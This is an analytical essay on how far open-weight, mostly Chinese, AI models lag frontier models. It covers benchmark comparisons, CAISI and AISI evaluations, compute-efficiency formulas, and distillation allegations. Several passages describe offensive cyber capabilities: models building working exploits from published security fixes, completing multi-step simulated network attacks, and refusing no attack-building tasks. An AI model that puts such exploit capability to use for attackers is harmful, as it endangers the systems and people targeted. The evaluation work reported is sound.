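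The broadest evidence is the analysis of 17 benchmarks that put open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Nine of the benchmarks are public, and the other eight keep their questions more or less secret. The analysts measured the lag at a series of score thresholds on each benchmark and got about 110 usable results.

On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The two kinds have no benchmarks in common, so the trend is probably real.

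The analysts suspect that makers of open-weight models train towards public benchmarks, or don't fully remove the questions from their training data. They guess that the lag on real work is longer still. But the private tests in their collection also cover different subjects from the public ones. All three reasoning benchmarks are private, and the lag is clearly longer in reasoning than in any other subject. Followers might do badly on those puzzles even if they were public, so secrecy may explain only part of the difference in lag between private and public tests.

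The data have other weaknesses. Many of the older scores come from the developers themselves. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower a model's score. The analysts also had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge whether missing results made each lag unreliable. They overruled it several times, always to include a lag it had rejected.

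Some of the private tests aren't fully private either, and the leaks favour the leaders, which could make followers look further behind than they are. OpenAI, for example, has 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. But this access didn't seem to help GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch AI reported in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* that the model solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 that Epoch had kept back.

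### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, and two of them were held out. One was PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting programs in a different programming language. The other was a set of ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles that only a few outside companies may have seen.

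| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, held-out) | 46% | not tested | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software, held-out) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
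| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| Overall rating | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1,260 |

CAISI calculates the overall rating with item response theory, the method behind the ECI. It calls the result an Elo score, after the rating system used in chess. Every 200 points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

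ratio of odds = 3^(gap in points / 200)

Opus 4.6 scores 199 points above V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are about three times as high. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance, Opus 4.6 has about a 75% chance.

GPT-5.5 scores 460 points above V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, so its odds of solving a given task are 12 to 14 times as high, depending on how we round the scale. It should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, and about 60% of those that V4 Pro has a one-in-ten chance of solving.

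The percentages in the table suggest smaller ratios, only four to five on the three tests with the widest gaps. This is because every benchmark includes some tasks that both models do easily and some that neither can do, and these bring the two averages closer.

V4 Pro roughly matched or beat Opus 4.6 on all five science and maths tests but clearly lost on both held-out tests. DeepSeek may have trained it towards the public tests. The two software benchmarks seem to support this, since V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public one and 16 points behind on PortBench.

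But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, got almost the same software scores as V4 Pro. CTF-Archive is also public, yet V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 on it by 14 points. We'd expect these results from a generally weaker model on a mix of easier and harder tests. DeepSeek may also have trained towards the public tests, but CAISI's scores don't show it.

The same disagreement arose over Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. Z.ai placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. CAISI judged it about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb had put it 3.4 months behind.

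### Whether CAISI is a fair judge

There are good reasons to be wary of CAISI's figures. Outsiders can't check a private test, and CAISI hadn't yet published a full description of PortBench when it reported V4 Pro's score. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls on AI chips and has an interest in showing that the controls work.

The department hasn't hidden its loyalties. In September 2025 CAISI tested three earlier DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks and found that they trailed most in software and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent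 agency.)

In its defence, CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results. It ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the result. It also published findings that favour DeepSeek, including that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs.

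CAISI's choice of maths tests probably helped DeepSeek too. V4 Pro scored 96% or more on all three, beating Opus 4.6 on each. A harder test might have exposed a weakness, as one did with Kimi K3 three months later.

CAISI committed to its tests in advance, but it could still have picked subjects that suit American models. It weights each field equally, even though cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one test each among the nine. V4 Pro did badly on both, so a different but equally reasonable selection could have given a shorter lag. But Epoch, which isn't part of any government, also put V4 Pro about eight and a half months behind in its September 2026 scores, so eight months is much more believable than DeepSeek's figure of two.

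### The lag in cybersecurity

Several evaluators have tested the same models on cybersecurity, so their results are easier to compare than in most fields. The evaluators usually find that followers lag by four to seven months.

| Model | Evaluator | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | almost 7 |
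| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, several benchmarks | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, combined index | 6 to 7 |

Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by six to ten months, so the gap has narrowed, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Followers do worse on long tasks than on short ones. V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.5 at AISI's short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and hadn't been the best model for this work. AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

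*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 improved on GLM-5.2 but stayed well behind the leading models on a simulated network attack. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven.

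The other test, ExploitBench, measures how well models can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, and it gives credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32% even though it didn't complete the most serious kind of attack for any of the 41 flaws. The best models completed it for 20 on average.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and understanding software flaws, just above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). (Zhipu is Z.ai's name in China.) But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 was still well behind on Epoch's cyber index, which combines about 15 benchmarks, most of them about building attacks, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Claude Mythos Preview had already come close to the highest possible score on CyberGym in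 the spring, so a narrow win there months later is weak evidence of who leads.

Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months may also overstate how long GLM-5.3 took to catch up. Its October newsletter described "today's best open-weight model" as level with closed models from that long ago. If Epoch counted back from October, the lag was only four to five months when Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

That would put GLM-5.3 close to the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April. Anthropic's researchers partly agree. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on its own, which Mythos Preview was the first model to do. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer and wants tighter rules on Chinese models, so its researchers have a reason to stress how capable GLM-5.3 is.

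The security firm Irregular gave a less favorable assessment. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the firm's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, a record for an open-weight model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

### How a score can flatter a follower

**Contamination** happens when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data, so its score can partly reflect memorized answers. Developers' filters miss paraphrased questions, as DeepSeek admitted about R1, but keeping the test questions private largely prevents contamination.

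A developer can **train towards a test** without having its questions, by writing thousands of practice tasks that resemble it and rewarding the model for solving them. Cloutier and colleagues say this is easy with public benchmarks. The model does get better at such tasks, but the improvement may not carry over to anything else. Keeping a test private does less to prevent this, because developers can often guess what kind of task it contains.

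Leaders can train towards tests too, so this makes followers look closer than they are only if followers do it more. The analysts who used 17 benchmarks think followers do, because large closed labs have more business customers to learn from and care relatively less about benchmark scores.

A test is **saturated** when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer show which is more capable. GLM-5.2 scored 98% on one of CAISI's maths exams and Mythos Preview scored 95%. On PortBench, which was not saturated, Mythos Preview scored 80%, almost twice GLM-5.2's score.

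**Narrow strengths** can make a model look equal to the leaders if its developer chooses the tests. scaling01 notes that Moonshot's 35 benchmarks for K3 left out serious mathematics, cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and work with very long documents. Front-end coding was another narrow strength. The Decoder reported that K3 ranked first in it but had a weak result on FrontierMath.

Even on FrontierMath's hardest problems, K3 wasn't as far behind as it might seem. It scored 39%, apparently passing GPT-5.2 Pro, which had set a record of 31% on the same tier. scaling01's claim that K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath probably referred to the easier tiers or a different version of the test.

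Leading models have uneven strengths as well. In October, Epoch gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same ECI, 166. But Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 32% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 16% on 60 programming tasks that require the judgement of a very senior engineer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had beaten both on the Artificial Analysis index, scored 17%. Surge sells training data to AI developers and designed the test itself, so its exact figures deserve some caution. Still, Gemini is a leading model, so its low score is hard to explain as a weakness peculiar to followers.

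**Differences in computation** rarely show up in scores. Two models can get the same score even if one writes far more text to reach its answers or needs many more chips to run. scaling01 thinks K3 reasons less efficiently than American models. That matters for a country short of chips, because it can run fewer copies of the model at once. He therefore thinks even his own estimates of the lag are too short.

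### Where scores understate followers

A model with a lower score can still be better value. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4 Pro at $0.28. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. V4 Pro's eight-month lag matters little to buyers whose work it can already do reliably.

Some followers cost more. K3 costs roughly $12 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which Axios compares to the price of Anthropic's mid-range models. In 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance.

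Evaluators may also fail to get the best performance out of open-weight models. AISI says it probably underestimates them slightly because it made no special effort to tune its set-up for them. GLM-5.2's maths scores fell by 5 to 10% when CAISI left out the instructions that Z.ai recommends.

The cybersecurity tests compare followers with versions of the leading models that most people can't use. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off, to measure their full ability. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's attack-building tasks, while the public versions of the other three models block many such requests. An ordinary customer might therefore get more help from GLM-5.2 than from a more capable closed model. This affects who can use a given capability, though it doesn't make Z.ai any better at building AI.

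Followers sometimes do well on private tests, too. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 second to Claude Fable 5 on its private test of long office tasks. K3 also matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill that scaling01 considers valuable because it speeds up AI experiments.

Other evidence comes from outside benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues say GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion. Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. Token volume shows heavy use but doesn't measure how hard the work is, and low prices encourage people to use more tokens.

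GLM models have done some clearly hard work. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built working attacks for about $1,000 each. The model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

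Tests of K3 in July showed that open-weight models had not closed the gap in cybersecurity, although Uren (2026) had written in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that they had. But the defenders at Hugging Face needed only a model that was good enough for the job.

Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, even though K3 scored higher on the tests they chose. They give some of the credit to the software Anthropic built around its models, such as the coding tool Claude Code. A follower can match a leading model's scores and still have to build a product that people prefer to use.

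## Why catching up takes less compute than going first

Premise 3, that leads during takeoff will be about as short as they have been so far, depends on why followers have caught up so quickly. One cause is that the compute needed to reach any given level of capability falls every year, so a follower can reach the leader's old level with a smaller budget than the leader had.

### How old levels get cheaper

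Part of the fall in cost comes from hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth in compute per dollar at about 1.5 times a year over six decades. The rest comes from better methods, including model design, training procedure and the choice of training data. The two gains multiply. If better methods cut the compute needed to a quarter in a year, and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, the cost falls to a sixth.

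Reaching an old level of AI performance becomes very cheap after a few years. Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

Language models show the same pattern. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a rough guess at the causes of this 600-fold fall in cost: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips.

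### Catching up and moving the frontier

Better methods help leaders too, but not necessarily by the same amount. The catch-up gain is how much less compute a developer needs to reach a level someone has already reached. The frontier gain is how much better a model the leader can build with a given amount of compute because its methods have improved.

Catch-up gains are easier to measure than frontier gains, because somebody eventually trains a model that matches the earlier one with less compute. To measure frontier gains, we would need to know how well last year's methods would have done with this year's compute, and nobody runs that experiment at full scale.

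Catch-up gains may be larger because a follower knows that the level is reachable and may know roughly how the leader got there. It can also use distillation, training its model on the leader's outputs. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level but doesn't take anyone past the best existing model.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the compute needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, and by a factor of almost 8,000 when smaller developers are included. The paper finds that efficient methods matter most below the frontier, where developers use them to build small models that perform well for their size.

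### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to pretrain a language model to a given level of performance fell by about two-thirds each year.

Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about 4x a year. He has inside knowledge of the field but showed no calculation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects that seven years at this rate would give a factor of 16,000, which seems far too large for the changes in methods since 2018. It suggests that the estimate may involve double counting. For example, a company that buys more chips may find that they sit idle more often, and its engineers may then fix the problem. Crediting the engineers with an efficiency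 gain and also counting all the new chips as extra compute would count part of the same improvement twice.

Aaron Scher got much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis index for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several score thresholds, he selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line to those models' compute over time, and the slope gave the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score.

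The median across his thresholds was 16 times a year. An average weighted toward the thresholds he trusted most was 57, which he rounded to 60. He forecast 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 times | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 |
| Amodei | 4 times | His own guess |
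| Scher, median | 16 times | Benchmark scores, 2023 to 2025 |
| Scher, weighted average | 57 times | The same scores |
| Scher, forecast | 20 times (2 to 200) | His results and earlier studies |
| Epoch AI's Anson Ho | 10 times (2 to 50) | His judgement of the published estimates |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining and ends before reasoning models appeared. Scher's scores include the benefit of later training stages, and by one estimate that Ho cites, the first reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to using about ten times as much compute. Scher also kept distilled models in his data, reasoning that real followers can use distillation. That is the right choice for measuring how fast followers catch up, but it makes his figures a poor measure of the gain at the frontier.

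Scher's method also has problems, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised in reply. Shah first argued that the high figures came mainly from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people think these models used a lot of compute to make up for weak methods, so any efficient model that matched them later would look like a huge advance. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. Shah therefore withdrew his claim that they drove the results, though he still thought the drop was large for only two models.

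Shah's other objections are stronger. Scher's estimates ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year depending on the threshold, which suggests the method is very sensitive to a few models. Newer models' scores may also come partly from training towards benchmarks or from benchmark questions in their training data. And reasoning models do some of their computing when people use them, so counting only training compute understates how much they need.

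Scher and Shah ended up with fairly similar forecasts. Scher predicted that by September 2026 someone would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on the Artificial Analysis index with a twentieth of its training compute, and Shah's central guess was about a thirteenth. Shah thought even his own forecast overstated true catch-up, but he agreed that a threefold yearly drop in the compute needed was too low an estimate. The forecasts are hard to check because Artificial Analysis has since changed its scale. V3.2-Exp scored 66 on the 2025 scale, and the best model of October 2026 scored 58 on the new one.

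Ho's 10 times a year is a reasonable middle figure, but the evidence hardly rules out 4 or 30.

### From efficiency to months

A simple model turns these rates into lags. Suppose the leader reaches some level with an amount of compute C, and the compute needed for that level falls by a factor r each year. After t years, the level takes C / r^t. A follower with 1/k of the leader's compute can afford it once r^t equals k, so:

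lag in years = ln k / ln r

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the lag in months.

| Follower's compute | r = 4 | r = 10 | r = 20 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the leader's | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| A tenth | 20 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| A hundredth | 40 | 24 | 18 | 13 |

The model assumes that capability depends only on compute and methods, that the follower learns each new method as soon as anyone does, and that r is the same at every scale. It also leaves out the months the follower needs to train and release its model.

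Epoch found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025. If Chinese labs had a tenth of their American rivals' compute, r in the formula would have to be about 50, near the top of Scher's range, to give that lag.

But the formula also assumes that the follower's budget never grows. If the follower's training compute grows by a factor g each year, the lag is shorter:

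lag in years = ln k / (ln r + ln g)

*From AGI to ASI* reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If a follower's compute grows at that rate too, an r of 13 is enough to explain how it catches up in seven months with a tenth of the compute. Even with Amodei's r of 4, the lag would be ten months instead of 20.

The follower may also have had more than a tenth of the leader's compute. Amodei guessed that DeepSeek's chip count was within a factor of two or three of a major American company's. Even with a fixed budget and his r of 4, that gives a lag of six to nine and a half months, close to the seven to ten months by which he thought DeepSeek trailed. Since several combinations of r, k and g fit the same record, we can't conclude from short lags alone that efficiency is improving as fast as Scher found.

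The formula also shows that a long lead requires a large advantage in compute. With an r of 10 and a follower whose compute grows fourfold a year, each doubling of the leader's compute advantage adds only a little over two months to the lead. A one-year lead takes 40 times the follower's compute, and a two-year lead takes 1,600 times. If the follower's compute stops growing, 10 times is enough for one year and 100 times for two. A policy that limits a rival's chips would therefore lengthen the lead partly by slowing the growth of the rival's compute, on top of the effect of any initial gap.

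### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek used to make R1, is the best-known case of a follower training a strong model cheaply. The final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Gregory Allen used in testimony to Congress, that comes to $5.6 million.

DeepSeek's claimed training cost of $5.58 million is what it would cost to rent the chips for one successful run. Bank of America called the claim misleading because the figure leaves out research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the same generation as the H800s used for the run, worth about $1 billion. If all of them had worked as fast as the H800s, they could have finished the run in 56 hours. Most of DeepSeek's spending on chips therefore went on something other than that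 run.

V3's training run was still small. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares it with the run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip-hours on more powerful chips. V3 used about an eleventh as many chip-hours, came out five months later and scored higher on the ECI. If that were the normal pace of progress, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability would fall by a factor of about 300 a year. More likely, Llama used a lot of compute for its level of capability, as Shah said.

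Amodei compares V3 with his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he says cost "a few $10M's" to train. He estimates that, on the normal trend, a model of Sonnet's quality would have been three to four times cheaper to train by the time DeepSeek trained V3. He judges V3 to be worse than Sonnet by the equivalent of another factor of two in compute, so V3 would be on trend if it cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. It would beat the trend only if Sonnet had cost more than $45 million.

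The weakest step in Amodei's argument is the factor of two he allows for V3 being less capable than Sonnet. V3 scored slightly higher than Sonnet on the ECI, although Amodei says Sonnet was much better at real-world coding. Without that factor, V3 beats his trend if Sonnet cost more than about $22 million, and his figure of "a few" tens of millions suggests it did. But at Ho's rate of 10 times a year, the cost would fall to about a fifth over the roughly eight months between the two training runs. V3 was probably cheaper than Amodei allows, but not by enough to need a special explanation. Amodei also notes that a Chinese company had never before been the first to show the expected fall in cost.

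### Why the largest spender can stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. More developers can reach a given level of capability because it costs less (the access effect), and every developer, including the richest, can reach a higher level on the same budget (the performance effect).

In Amodei's hypothetical coding tasks, $1 million buys a score of 20%, and each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points. If efficiency improves tenfold and the pattern continues, a developer with $10 million can reach 60%, which took $100 million before, while a developer with $100 million can reach 80%. The smaller developer has caught up with the old frontier but is still 20 points behind the new one.

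Falling compute requirements can therefore explain why followers reach each capability level quickly, but they don't imply that followers will ever catch up with the leader. In the formula, efficiency gains shorten the lag, but it stays above zero as long as the leader has more compute.

Leaders have also used their savings to build better models. Amodei says companies respond to better efficiency by spending more on training, because a more capable model is worth so much. In ChinaTalk, he added that spending has grown faster than costs have fallen. But the leader doesn't always have to spend more. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

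Pilz and colleagues expect the real gap to be wider than their basic model implies, because large developers have increased their spending faster than others and can keep some of their discoveries private. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that private methods contribute as much to efficiency as shared ones. A follower that gets only the shared half of the gains has a smaller r than the industry as a whole, so its lag is longer.

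They also describe a case in which the leader's advantage disappears. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on them barely improves their accuracy. When a task has a ceiling and the leader is near it, followers catch up in performance as well as access.

### Whether capabilities converge

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that something like this will happen to AI in general. Their "meek" models are those that developers train on small budgets. The argument uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as training compute grows:

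loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × compute^(−0.155)

No amount of compute can bring the figure below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part above 1.7 by only 30%, so the improvements keep shrinking.

They then imagine two developers who both start with $1,000. The first spends $1,000 on every model, while the second multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves by a factor of 1.4 each year and methods that improve by a factor of 2.8. With these numbers, the gap in loss between their models peaks at about 0.20 after three years and four months. It falls to 0.09 by year ten, even though the second developer then spends over 300,000 times as much as the first.

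In the same model, however, the poorer developer falls further behind when the gap is measured in time. In year ten, it reaches the loss that the richer one reached shortly after year five, a lag of almost five years. The lag grows by nearly six months every year. The developers' AI models converge only in the sense that the later improvements in loss are tiny.

Whether that counts as catching up depends on how much tiny improvements in loss matter. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), from the same MIT group, proves that under these assumptions any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, eventually converges, though most measures without a limit don't.

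This matters for long tasks. If a single mistake ruins a task, a model that fails on 2% of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of 34 steps, and a model that fails on 1% has an even chance of finishing one of 69. If both failure rates fall tenfold, the models succeed on 99.8% and 99.9% of steps, and those task lengths rise to about 350 and 690 steps. The gap between their success rates per step is then a tenth of what it was, but the gap between the task lengths they can manage is about ten times as large.

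Chess shows the same split. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger chess program is no more useful for beating people, but it still has the advantage against a weaker program. Fogelson and colleagues expect cheap AI models to catch up at some jobs and expensive ones to keep their lead at others.

There is little evidence yet to test the convergence claim. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best scores on MMLU-Pro. But those prices reflect the cost of running a model, and a rich company can make a cheap model by distilling its own expensive one. To compare training budgets, the researchers had to use parameter count as a stand-in for compute. The gap looked constant or growing, but they call this result inconclusive. They also doubt that their model of convergence applies to reinforcement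 learning or training on self-generated data, which have become central since R1, because AI trained in these ways may go beyond imitating human text.

Even if capabilities eventually converge, the gap widens before it narrows, and Fogelson and colleagues warn that it could widen for a long time. If takeoff happens in the fifth year, a gap that closes after twenty years matters as much for dominance as a permanent one.

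### Methods that pay off only at large scale

The lag formula and the convergence model both assume that better methods multiply everyone's compute by the same factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with old and new methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold total gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023, but the small-scale experiments could account for a gain of less than 100-fold.

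Most of the missing gain seems to come from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the older design at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extending that trend to 2023 compute budgets gives a factor of about 350. If the trend holds that far, large developers gained far more from the same published idea than small ones did.

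Ho notes that the experiments stop at about 10^18 operations, while the conclusions extend as far as 10^23, about 100,000 times more, and the effect of scale might change over that range.

Progress was also slow in other small experiments. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.57 a year, and better data contributed more than better model designs. They think newer designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't show.

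*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better methods stop helping once a developer lacks the compute to use them. In that model, a developer's capability cannot exceed the square of its training compute. A leader with ten times the follower's compute would therefore have a ceiling a hundred times as high. A follower whose compute stayed fixed would eventually stop catching up, however good the published methods became.

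Josephson finds that DeepSeek-V3's most important techniques work best at large scale, including its mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each token. DeepSeek had enough compute to benefit from these techniques, but most university laboratories don't. So far, methods that need scale have separated the few dozen best-equipped developers from everyone else more than they have separated OpenAI from DeepSeek. The lags between those developers would start to grow if the next important method helped only at a scale that no one but the leaders could reach.

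## What followers learn from leaders, and what happens when access is cut

Falling compute costs let a follower reach an old level of capability on a smaller budget, but the follower also has to know how to do it. Much of that knowledge has come from the leaders, who since 2023 have sold access to most of their best models and published a good deal of their research. If they stopped, lags during takeoff could be longer than those recorded so far, which would undermine premise 3.

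### Ideas, people and open weights

When a leader demonstrates a new capability, followers learn that the work is worth doing. OpenAI disclosed very little about how it trained o1, yet Google and three Chinese companies had comparable models within months. scaling01 lists followers' ability to see which direction the leaders have taken as one possible reason for China's fast progress.

Published research gives followers the method too. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, OpenAI and Google developed many of the field's main innovations, including modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI expects labs with plenty of compute to keep finding new methods at least as fast as other labs. If so, followers must either rely on the leaders to keep publishing or work out what the leaders did.

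Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. This probably helps American companies catch up with each other more than it helps Chinese companies catch up. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for price differences, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Knowledge also spreads through theft. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

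Developers learn the most from open-weight models, because they can run and modify the models themselves. American companies also benefit. According to the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the American lab Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its own model, Inkling. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, suggests that open models may be easier to learn from than closed ones. A developer without access to Claude or GPT can still learn from the best open-weight models, which are only months behind.

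### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the original technique, described in 2015, the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave each possible output. Today developers usually collect the teacher's written answers and train the student to predict them, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. The student learns more from an answer with full working than from a mark of right or wrong, because it can imitate every step. DeepSeek openly used distillation when it trained small models on R1's answers.

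CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes four uses for a teacher:

- It can write new practice problems and solutions.
- It can supply chains of thought for the student to imitate.
- It can clean the student's training data by finding errors and duplicates.
- It can grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

Grading matters most for complicated tasks. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a student has correctly rewritten a large piece of software.

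Companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. The dispute is about developers that collect a competitor's outputs on a huge scale without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers would have to get it through resellers and false accounts.

### The allegations of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

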